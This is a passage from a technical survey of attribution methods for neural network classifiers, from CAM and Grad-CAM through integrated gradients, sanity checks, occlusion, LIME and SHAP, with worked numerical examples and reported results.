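Changing networks to fit the method usually lowered their accuracy by one to two percentage points. Zhou and colleagues tested the maps by drawing boxes around the bright areas and comparing these with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. A photograph counted as an error if none of five guesses had both the right label and a well-placed box. The error rate was 37.1 percent, compared with 34.2 percent for AlexNet, an older network whose training, unlike theirs, included boxes. They also compared average pooling with max pooling in the same design. The two versions classified about equally well, but the boxes were wrong for 43.0 percent of the photographs with average pooling and 45.3 percent with max pooling. Zhou and colleagues had expected this because average pooling rewards a network for responding to every distinctive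 part of an object, while one part is enough for max pooling.

### How Grad-CAM can mark unused places

Many networks do not end in average pooling and one linear layer. Grad-CAM replaces CAM's weights with gradients, which any convolutional network has. For each channel f, it averages the gradient of the class score s over all N positions and uses the result as the channel's weight:

αᶠ = (1/N) Σₓᵧ ∂s/∂Aᶠ(x, y)

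map(x, y) = max(0, Σ_f αᶠ Aᶠ(x, y))

It takes in the activations of a chosen layer and the gradients of one class score, and gives out a grid of values that are never negative. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced a fault to the averaging step. If the final linear layer reads every position separately, the same channel can have a large weight in one place and none in another, and averaging erases the difference. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

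map(x, y) = Σ_f ∂s/∂Aᶠ(x, y) · Aᶠ(x, y)

A layer with one channel and three positions is enough to show the problem. Let the score be s = 4A₁ + 0A₂ − 1A₃, so that the gradients are 4, 0 and −1 and their average is 1:

| Position | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

The score is 4 + 0 − 2 = 2, which is also the sum of the HiResCAM column. Grad-CAM marks the second position most strongly, although the score does not depend on it. It also marks the third position, which lowers the score, more strongly than the first.

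The values in a HiResCAM map add up to the class score, apart from an added constant, if the map is computed at the last convolutional layer and a single linear layer follows. For networks with several layers after the convolutions, Draelos and Carin could not guarantee that either HiResCAM or Grad-CAM shows which locations the network used. In networks of the kind CAM requires, every position in a channel has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients changes nothing, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map up to a constant factor. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets are of this kind, so averaging causes no error at their last convolutional layer.

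Draelos and Carin therefore built variants of ResNet and DenseNet without average pooling. Across twenty classes of objects, the average distance between Grad-CAM's map and the places the network used ranged from 0.63 to 3.03. HiResCAM's distance was always 0 because the proof makes its map the standard of comparison, but the experiments showed that Grad-CAM's distance was never 0. In examples from chest CT scans, Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM marked the lung.

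People may still prefer Grad-CAM's map, even though it is less accurate. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method had produced which. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's marked area to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin argued that overlap with the object cannot measure whether a map is correct, because a correct map for a network that recognises boats by the water would mark the water. Grad-CAM passes tests that check whether randomising the network's weights changes the map, but those tests cannot rule out the averaging fault.

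Researchers still evaluate maps by overlap. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compares Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps with outlines of lesions in 49 retinal images. The classifier is a transformer, and nonlinear steps follow the layer that produces the maps, so HiResCAM's guarantee does not apply. Low overlap could mean the map is wrong or the classifier relies on something other than the lesions.

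### BagNets

The gap between positions in the last layer and pixels in the photograph disappears if each position can respond only to a small patch. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such networks and named them BagNets. They started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which do not look at neighbouring positions. The network turns each patch of 9, 17 or 33 pixels square into 2,048 numbers, a linear layer turns those into evidence for each class, and the class score is the average of the evidence over all patches:

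s_c = (1/P) Σᵢ w_c·φ(patchᵢ)

Here P is the number of patches and φ is the part of the network that processes each patch. The formula does not depend on where the patches are, much as a bag-of-words classifier does not depend on word order.

With patches of 33 pixels, the correct label was among the BagNet's five highest-scoring classes for 87.6 percent of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5 percent, about the same as AlexNet's. The patches with the most evidence also showed that BagNets relied on some unexpected features. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs tend to hold the fish up. In one photograph, green cucumber pieces with apple-like edges led to the label "Granny Smith" instead of "cleaver".

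A BagNet's classification can depend only on the patch scores shown in its heatmap, so the heatmap is reliable in a way that those of most networks are not. Brendel and Bethge tested in several ways whether ordinary networks work similarly. In one test, they scrambled photographs into textures that keep local detail but lose the overall shape. VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, still classified 79.4 percent of them correctly, compared with 90.1 percent of the originals.

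They also masked patches one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate changes in score must add up to the joint change if the patches are far enough apart, so those patches can't be redundant in the way the two praise words are in the three-word classifier. In VGG-16, the changes nearly added up for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but the mismatch was larger in deeper and more accurate networks.

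Finally, they masked the 100 small squares that a heatmap ranked highest, about an eighth of the image, and recorded the average probability of the leading class. On ResNet-50, masking by the heatmap of the 17-pixel BagNet lowered this probability to 0.263. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT lowered it only to 0.379, even though it uses ResNet-50 itself. On VGG-16 the results were nearly equal, at 0.151 for the BagNet and 0.162 for DeepLIFT. This is fairly good evidence that ordinary networks depend on many of the same small patches as the BagNet. It does not show that they combine the patches by simple addition, and the results for deeper networks suggest that they do not.

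### Hidden attention matrices in recurrent models

Mamba is a design for processing sequences that researchers introduced as a faster alternative to transformers. Its core is a selective state-space layer, which reads the input one element at a time and keeps a running summary, the state h. At step t it computes

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Aₜ sets how much of the old state survives, Bₜ how much of the new input enters, and Cₜ how the state becomes output. All three depend on the input. The layer never computes weights over earlier elements, but Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed how to recover such weights by substituting each state into the next. Starting from an empty state, the first two outputs are

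y₁ = C₁B₁x₁

y₂ = C₂A₂B₁x₁ + C₂B₂x₂

and in general yₜ is the sum of αₜⱼxⱼ over all steps j up to t, with

αₜⱼ = Cₜ(Aₜ · … · Aⱼ₊₁)Bⱼ

When j = t, the product in brackets is empty, so αₜₜ = CₜBₜ. The numbers αₜⱼ form a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each input. Unlike softmax weights, they can be negative and need not sum to one. In earlier state-space layers, A, B and C were the same for every input, so the matrix was fixed and the layer was a convolution.

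Like attention weights, the matrix can mislead about what would happen if the input changed. Suppose B and C are always 1, the inputs are 2, 2 and 1, A₂ is 0.9 and A₃ is 0.1. The third output is then 0.09·2 + 0.1·2 + 1·1 = 1.38, and the third input seems to supply most of it. If replacing that input with 0 raises A₃ to 0.9, the output becomes 0.81·2 + 0.9·2 = 3.42. The third input had been suppressing the other two, which its share of the original sum did not show.

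There are also too many matrices to inspect. In each layer, a small vision model based on Mamba has 384 channels, each with its own matrix, whereas a comparable transformer has three attention heads. Ali and colleagues averaged over the channels, which can make positive and negative entries cancel, and then combined the layers using attention rollout or gradients.

A Mamba block contains more than the recurrence. A short convolution precedes it, and a gate multiplies its output. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, included both. They wrote the convolution as a matrix M with shifted copies of the filter in its rows. The activation function after it multiplies each value v by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on v, so it becomes a diagonal matrix Z, and the gate becomes another diagonal matrix W. Leaving out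 constants and the layers that do not mix positions, the block is

y = Hx, with H = W α Z M

The same approach works for other recurrent designs if the recurrence is linear once the gate values are fixed. In Griffin, for instance, the state is hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + √(1 − aₜ²)·iₜxₜ, where aₜ and iₜ are gates. The weight of input j in state t is (aₜ · … · aⱼ₊₁)·√(1 − aⱼ²)·iⱼ. Wolf and colleagues also derived matrices for RWKV, another recurrent design.

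Both papers tested the matrices on ImageNet by masking between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels in order of relevance and averaging the classifier's accuracy. Masking the most relevant pixels first should lower accuracy quickly, and masking the least relevant first should preserve it:

| Source of the map | Masked first | Raw weights | Rollout | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, recurrence only | most relevant | 17.3 | 18.8 | 16.6 |
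| Mamba, whole block | most relevant | 13.3 | 12.8 | 11.4 |
| Transformer | most relevant | 20.7 | 20.6 | 15.4 |
| Mamba, recurrence only | least relevant | 34.0 | 41.9 | 39.6 |
| Mamba, whole block | least relevant | 47.7 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Transformer | least relevant | 40.8 | 43.5 | 48.1 |

The whole-block matrices did better than the recurrence alone in every column. This is the most useful comparison because both sets of maps explain the same Mamba classifier. Comparisons with the transformer are less certain because they involve a different classifier. Ali and colleagues suspected that Mamba is more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would lower its accuracy whichever pixels were blacked out first. They proposed blurring the patches instead.

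Wolf and colleagues also removed components from the formula and compared the resulting maps with outlines of the objects. The overlap was 62.5 percent with the full formula, 55.8 without the gate, 50.6 without the convolution and 53.2 with the recurrence alone. Removing the activation function made almost no difference. Draelos and Carin's objection can be raised against this overlap measure, but the masking test also indicated that a map of the recurrence alone leaves out much of what the block does.

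## Gradients: how the output responds to small changes

The gradient of a class score measures how fast the score changes when each part of the input changes slightly. It has one number for every pixel, so it avoids the mismatch between pixels and last-layer positions that affects class activation maps. It can also be computed for almost any neural network, because training usually requires gradients too. However, it describes only very small changes, and several methods try to overcome that limit.

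### One backward pass gives one map

For a class score s and inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the gradient is the list of derivatives

(∂s/∂x₁, …, ∂s/∂xₙ)

If ∂s/∂x₁ is 4, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.04. Each class score has its own gradient, and these gradients are the rows of the Jacobian that Graves described. For the digit classifier, each row can be reshaped into the 28 by 28 grid of the image.

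A backward pass computes one row. It starts at the chosen score and works back towards the input, multiplying derivatives on the way:

- At a weighted sum, each input receives the derivative multiplied by its own weight.
- A ReLU passes the derivative on if it is on, and passes on zero if it is off.
- Max pooling sends the derivative to the largest value and zero to the others.

If a value feeds several units, the backward pass adds up the derivatives that arrive from them. A single pass gives the derivative for every pixel, whereas changing the pixels one at a time would take a separate run of the network for each.

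Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this calculation to draw heatmaps for an ImageNet classifier. They started from a linear score, s = w·x + b, where the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is. Close to a given image x₀, a deep network behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the gradient at x₀. In a colour image, each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel. The map shows only the largest of their absolute values, so it does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

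Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object. To find the object, they took the top 5 percent of pixels in the map, extended them to areas of similar colour and drew a box around the result. With five guesses per photograph, they got the label or the box wrong for 46.4 percent of the test photographs, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner of that year's competition. Their network had learned from labels alone, unlike the winner's, so the map carries some information about location. But the colour step can recover an entire object from a few pixels with large gradients, and Draelos and Carin's objection to judging maps by overlap applies here too.

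### A gradient of zero for both praise words

The three-word classifier, s = 3(a + b − ab) − 2c, has the derivatives 3(1 − b) for "excellent", 3(1 − a) for "superb" and −2 for "dull". For the review with all three words, the gradient is (0, 0, −2). A gradient map would mark only "dull", although the label would turn negative if both praise words were removed.

The zero gradients are correct for small changes. Lowering a from 1 to 0.99 leaves the score at 1, because b is still 1. But no writer could make that change, because a review cannot contain 0.99 of a word.

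In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) traced this failure to outputs that level off, as in the capped network described earlier. They proposed a requirement, called sensitivity, that gradients violate: if an input differs from the reference input in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution.

### Integrated gradients

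Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x. It then multiplies each average by the amount that the input part changed:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

If the reference input for the three-word review is an empty text, a, b and c all equal α at a fraction α of the way along the line. The derivatives for "excellent" and "superb" are both 3(1 − α), which falls steadily from 3 to 0 and averages 1.5. The derivative for "dull" is always −2. The attributions are (1.5, 1.5, −2), which add up to 1, the difference between the review's score of 1 and the empty text's score of 0.

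This property, completeness, holds for any network whose score is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. It also ensures sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the reference input, that feature must receive the entire difference in output.

A program approximates the integral with an average over several points. For the review, 20 evenly spaced points ending at the full text give 1.425 for each praise word, and 100 points give 1.485. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5 percent of the integral. They advised checking whether the attributions add up to the difference in output and using more points if they do not.

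The attributions also depend on the reference input:

| Reference input | excellent | superb | dull | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty text | 1.5 | 1.5 | −2 | 1 |
| "dull" alone | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| "excellent" alone | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Every row is correct, but each divides up a different change in score. In the second row "dull" gets zero, although deleting it from the review would raise the score by 2. An input part always gets zero if it equals its reference value, so with an all-black reference image, the black strokes of a digit on white paper would get no attribution.

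Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a reference input that has a score near zero and contains no signal. For images they used black, and for text they set all the word vectors to zero. No real word has a zero vector, but they argued that zero vectors work because training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. They noted that an image of pure noise would also contain no signal, but that black may show edges more cleanly. Cleaner edges do not show that black gives a more faithful map.

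Most points on the line are also not realistic inputs. The formula for the three-word classifier can be rewritten with a hidden unit by replacing a + b − ab with 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b). The two versions agree on every possible review but differ at points in between. If each word appears in half of all reviews, an investigator might use 0.5 for each as the reference input. Integrated gradients then give (0.375, 0.375, −1) for the formula and (0, 0, −1) for the version with a hidden unit, so only the formula's map would mark the praise words.

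The method can still reveal suspicious dependences. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a convolutional text classifier that predicts what type of answer a question needs. The attributions highlighted sensible phrases such as "how many" for numerical answers, but also "charles" for a yes-or-no answer. The name may be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Replacing it with other names would test this directly.

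### SmoothGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting maps:

SG(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ)

Here E is the original map, usually the gradient, and each gᵢ is a fresh sample of noise. The average is less speckled than a single gradient map. In the three-word classifier with a hidden unit, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 sometimes pushes a + b below 1 and switches the unit on, so each praise word gets an attribution of about 0.24. With a standard deviation of 0.1, this almost never happens and the attributions stay practically zero. The amount of noise therefore determines how large a change the map reflects.

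Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score itself back through the layers. In its basic form, unit i with activation aᵢ receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j in the layer above, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 12 and −4, which add up to 8.

This basic rule fails on the review in the same way the gradient does. The score is 3 − 3h − 2c, where h is the hidden unit's value. Because h is 0, no relevance passes through it to the praise words. "Dull" receives −2, and the remaining 3 stays with the constant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that for ReLU networks without added constants, a common version called LRP-ε gives the gradient multiplied by the input. Other versions use different rules for different layers and can give different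 maps.

LRP can also assign different attributions to two networks that give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that such differences could reflect accidents of training. A researcher studying the internal computation might accept these differences, but they are a drawback for finding out how the output depends on the input. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SmoothGrad avoids this problem.

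### Randomising weights and labels

A map can look convincing because it traces the outlines in a photograph, whatever the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests to detect this problem. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the new maps with the original. In the second, they trained one network on correct labels and another on shuffled labels. The second network had to memorise its training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change in both tests.

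The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, and SmoothGrad's changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, failed most clearly. Its maps did not change even when all the weights were random, and they still marked most of the digit when the labels were shuffled. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by guided backpropagation's, also produced unchanged maps when all the weights were random.

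With integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the plus and minus signs of the attributions, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. They attributed the surviving outline to the multiplication by the input, which keeps a black background at zero whatever the gradient is, so the digit or bird remains visible.

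Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had influenced the results. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and an untrained one may both respond to it, and their similar maps could both be right. They designed tasks in which the relevant area would differ from the area an untrained network responds to. In one task, each image combined two photographs from different groups of classes, and only the one from the first group determined the label. The trained network reached an accuracy of about 0.77. In their example with an espresso and a baboon, guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for the untrained one.

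These examples undermine the claim that guided backpropagation never reflects what a network has learned, but they do not show that it is reliable on ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld accepted that a useful map must depend on the network, but thought this requirement might be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems with the measurement too. The structural similarity index, a common measure of how similar two maps are, depends on how their pixel values vary together. The values in two maps of unrelated noise barely vary together, so such maps do very well in a test that rewards change. Gradient maps are noisy, which could explain part of their success.

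They also pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, random layers above them cannot make the score depend on it. A faithful map would therefore leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of VGG-16, LRP maps kept many of the same blank areas.

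In a separate test, they replaced patches of photographs with blurred copies, in the order given by each map. The output fell much faster with guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP than with the gradient or integrated gradients. Some of these researchers had helped to invent LRP, so an independent replication would be valuable. The result may also simply reflect the fact that the gradient measures the effect of small changes, while blurring a patch is a large change.

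If a method fails the randomisation tests, there is therefore reason to suspect it, though the failure may be due to the choice of task or similarity measure. Passing the tests is weak evidence in a method's favour, because random noise also passes them.

### Large gradients on uninformative pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients matter more for the prediction than pixels with small ones. Their procedure, DiffROAR, has four steps:

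1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k percent of pixels and another that keeps only the bottom k percent. Set all the other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network on each copy.
4. Subtract the accuracy of the network trained on the bottom pixels from the accuracy of the one trained on the top pixels.

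A positive result means the highly ranked pixels carry more information about the label. Random rankings give zero on average. Shah and colleagues repeated the test five times for each setting, with k ranging from 5 to 100 percent.

On photographs of house numbers, a simple network without convolutions gave positive results at every k below 100 percent. On small images of clothing, the same kind of network did no better than random rankings for most values of k. ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet gave negative results whenever k was below 40 percent. For these networks, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest.

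Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, made the results mostly positive. With 10 percent of the pixels kept, the results on house numbers were roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those for ordinary networks.

DiffROAR is an imperfect test of dependence because the new networks may use information that the original network ignored. The shape of the blacked-out area could also reveal the label, even if the remaining pixels do not. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which it is known which part of each image determines the label. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that gives no information about it.

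The trained networks labelled 99.99 percent of the test images correctly. Setting all pixels in the pattern block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged, so by this test the label did not depend on the pattern. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks were large in both blocks. When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients were large only in that block.

Shah and colleagues called this effect "feature leakage": the gradient also marks places where informative features appear in other images. For example, suppose the score is s = x₁ + x₂, and the informative signal is in x₁ for some images and in x₂ for others. The gradient is (1, 1) for every image, even when x₂ is 0. For a simplified version of the dataset, Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one very wide hidden layer can separate the classes as well as possible and still have equally large gradients at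 every position where the signal might occur.

The derivatives are correct even when leakage occurs. Raising x₂ from 0 to 0.01 would raise the score, as the gradient predicts. The mistake is to assume that the map shows what produced the score for this image. Adversarially trained networks had gradients that marked the digit and suppressed the pattern, so the usefulness of a gradient map depends on how the network was trained.

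### Maps that change when the image barely does

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested how stable the maps are. They took 512 photographs that a small convolutional network labelled correctly and randomly made each pixel slightly brighter or darker, by 8 brightness levels. The labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels remained in the top 1,000. This held for gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The overall shape of the maps changed much less, so broad regions are more trustworthy than individual pixels.

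Deliberate changes had a stronger effect. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for changes of the same maximum size that would move the bright area of the map without changing the label. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the bright area from the truck to a cloud above it. The attack also worked on integrated gradients, though they were the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

The size of the effect depends on how sharply the gradient itself changes. For a small alteration δ,

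∇s(x + δ) − ∇s(x) ≈ Hδ

where H is the table of second derivatives of the score. A linear score has H = 0, so its gradient map never changes. A ReLU can change the map abruptly. At x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.99, the unit max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂) outputs 0.03 and has the gradient (2, −3). Raising x₂ to 1.01 lowers the output by only 0.03, but the gradient becomes (0, 0). Both gradients are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues drew the same distinction, and attributed the instability to the network rather than to the methods that measure it.

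Later measures of robustness often count such changes against the attribution method. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) objected in *Rethinking Robustness* that these measures largely ignore changes in the network's output. Two images that look almost identical to a person can get very different scores from the network. In one of their examples, the network mislabelled about half of the copies of an image after slight random noise was added. An accurate map should change in such cases, so penalising the change means penalising the method for the network's behaviour.

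They proposed comparing the map of an image x only with maps of images that are close to it and also have a similar score for the predicted class:

|s(x) − s(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ

Here x̃ is the second image, and δ and ρ limit how much the score and the pixels may differ. Kiourti and colleagues trained a separate image generator for each test image to produce such neighbours, then calculated the average distance between the maps. They compared well-trained and badly trained networks on digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. On the digits, the well-trained network was 99.1 percent accurate and the badly trained one about 69 percent. Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, while an earlier measure ranked them in a different order for each.

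A consistent ranking is desirable for judging the method separately from the network, but it does not prove that the ranking is right, since a map that never changed would be perfectly robust but useless. In their experiments, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, a measure of how well attributions match the effect of removing parts of the input. They also allowed the score to differ by as much as 5, a large margin because a drop of 5 divides the odds of the predicted class by about 148 if the other scores stay the same.

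A classifier's output can depend on its inputs differently for two reviews with the same score. The reviews "excellent" and "excellent, superb" both have a score of 3 in the three-word classifier, but their gradients are (3, 0, −2) and (0, 0, −2). The second praise word makes the first redundant, and a method that gave "excellent" the same attribution in both reviews would hide this difference. A change in output also cannot explain the results of Ghorbani and colleagues, because their alterations preserved the label and barely affected the network's confidence.

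### From small changes to replacement

A gradient map shows how fast, and in which direction, a classifier's score changes when one particular input changes slightly. This is the right measurement for some purposes, such as estimating the effect of slight camera noise. It also takes little computation, so it can help choose which pixels or words to test further.

Integrated gradients cover a larger change, but they describe changing all the input parts together gradually, which can give a different result from replacing one part. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the function min(x₁, x₂), which outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a reference input of zero for both. Along the straight line from the reference to the input, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients assign 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Yet replacing x₂ with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so an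 attribution of zero does not mean that a part is replaceable. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which the parts could be added, assign ½ to each.

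## Removing inputs and measuring the change in the output

An investigator can replace part of an input, run the classifier again, and measure the change in the output without access to the network's weights. The methods differ in how many parts they remove at once and how they combine the results. They all need a replacement for whatever they remove, and most of their problems come from choosing it.

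### One part at a time

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier locates the object itself or just uses the surrounding context. They covered one portion of a photograph after another with a grey square and recorded the classifier's output each time. This method is known as occlusion. Let r be a replacement mask, with 1 for the pixels under the square and 0 elsewhere, and let x′ be the reference input. Then

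xᵣ = (1 − r)·x + r·x′

effect of r = s(x) − s(xᵣ)

A positive effect means the covered area had raised the score. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) instead uses the relative fall in probability, 1 − p(xᵣ)/p(x), and adds it to every pixel under the mask. Either way, n positions of the square take n + 1 runs of the classifier. A square 32 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224 by 224 pixel image has 25 · 25 = 625 positions and so needs 626 runs.

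The map also depends on the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the gradient-based method of that name, compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. Size also determines which redundancies a map can reveal. In the three-word review, a window reveals the dependence on praise only if it covers both "excellent" and "superb", which a short window cannot do if the two words are at opposite ends of the review.

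Li and colleagues applied the same idea to text in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016). They erased words, phrases, single dimensions of the word vectors and hidden units. *Sequential Interpretability* (2020), a review, gives their measure for a dimension d over a collection E of texts:

I(d) = (1/|E|) Σₑ (S(e) − S(e, ¬d)) / S(e)

Here S(e) is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, and S(e, ¬d) is the same quantity after the erasure, so an erasure that harms the prediction gives a negative value. Because the measure is relative, it is very sensitive to the classifier's initial confidence. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 gives −9.5, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 gives only −0.36.

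Li and colleagues also looked for erasures that improve a decision, to find words that a network wrongly relies on. These cases need checking by hand. For example, erasing "dull" from the three-word review makes the classifier more confident that the review is positive, but the word is legitimate evidence against that label.

### Averaging over possible replacements

A grey square shows how the classifier reacts to grey. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), instead filled each patch with several different samples and averaged the resulting probabilities. Their method, prediction difference analysis, compares this average with the original probability on a logarithmic scale:

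p(c | x without w) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(c | x with sample s in patch w)

evidence(w) = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without w)

The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). If removing a patch lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9 to 1, and the patch's score is log₂(9/1) ≈ 3.17. The method repeats this measurement, moving the patch one pixel at a time, and each pixel's score is the average score of all the patches that covered it.

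For an image n pixels wide and a patch k pixels wide, this method takes S(n − k + 1)² + 1 runs of the classifier, where S is the number of samples per patch. Zintgraf and colleagues used 10 samples per patch, so an image 224 pixels wide with patches 10 pixels wide would need 462,251 runs. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) reports that some large models could take over an hour per image.

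Marginal sampling takes the samples from the same patch in other images, regardless of the surrounding pixels. Conditional sampling draws pixel values that are likely given the surrounding pixels, which Zintgraf and colleagues modelled with a normal distribution. They found the conditional maps more targeted and thought that marginal sampling overrates pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), an earlier paper on the algorithm, states that under conditional sampling a feature must both matter for the class and be hard to predict from its surroundings to count as relevant.

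Conditional sampling can completely hide a dependence. Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 3 if it contains "excellent" and 0 otherwise, and suppose "excellent" and "superb" always occur together, in half of all reviews. In a review with both words, marginal sampling leaves out "excellent" half the time, so the average score falls from 3 to 1.5. Conditional sampling always puts "excellent" back because "superb" is still in the review, so the measured change is zero even though "excellent" is the only word the classifier uses.

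*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the marginal and conditional averages agree only when the features are independent. Conditional sampling keeps the inputs realistic, which helps if the classifier will only receive inputs like those in the data. It is a poor choice for finding shortcuts, because a shortcut causes errors when two things that usually occur together appear separately. For example, if a classifier recognizes ships by the water around them, sampling a replacement for the water given the hull will most likely produce more water, so the output may barely change and the shortcut can go unnoticed.

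### Random masks and linear fits

Removing parts one at a time misses redundancy, and removing every possible pair or triple takes too many runs. *RISE* (2018) uses a random sample of masks, each of which hides many parts at once. The importance of part i is, in essence, the average output over the masks that keep it:

importance(i) = Σⱼ (1 − rⱼᵢ)·p(x under mask j) / Σⱼ (1 − rⱼᵢ)

N masks require N runs of the classifier. For the score of the three-word classifier, with all eight selections of words equally likely, the formula gives 2 for "excellent", 2 for "superb" and 0.25 for "dull". The order is sensible, but "dull" gets a positive value even though it always lowers the score, because the formula doesn't compare the masks that keep a word with those that hide it. Subtracting the average score over the masks that hide each word would give 1.5, 1.5 and −2.

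LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, uses random masks too but fits a linear formula to the outputs. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, describe a version for images:

1. Divide the image into regions and make 1,000 copies, each with a random selection of regions turned off.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the score of the originally predicted class.
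3. Find the weights w that minimise Σⱼ (sⱼ − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzⱼᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ², where zⱼᵢ is 1 if copy j kept region i and 0 otherwise. The last term holds the weights down.

LIME uses the weights of its fitted linear formula as the attribution map. With all eight versions of the review counted equally and λ close to zero, it also gives (1.5, 1.5, −2). But no linear formula can capture the fact that the second praise word adds nothing, so the fitted formula, 0.75 + 1.5a + 1.5b − 2c, misses the true score by 0.75 on all eight versions.

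The result also depends on which copies count as near the original. If the fit includes only the full review and the three versions with one word missing, the weights are (0, 0, −2), the same as for single removals.

### Shapley values and redundancy

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies them to the inputs of a classifier. Write v(S) for the score when only the parts in the set S are present. The value of part i is its average contribution over all sets it could join:

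φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·(v(S with i) − v(S))

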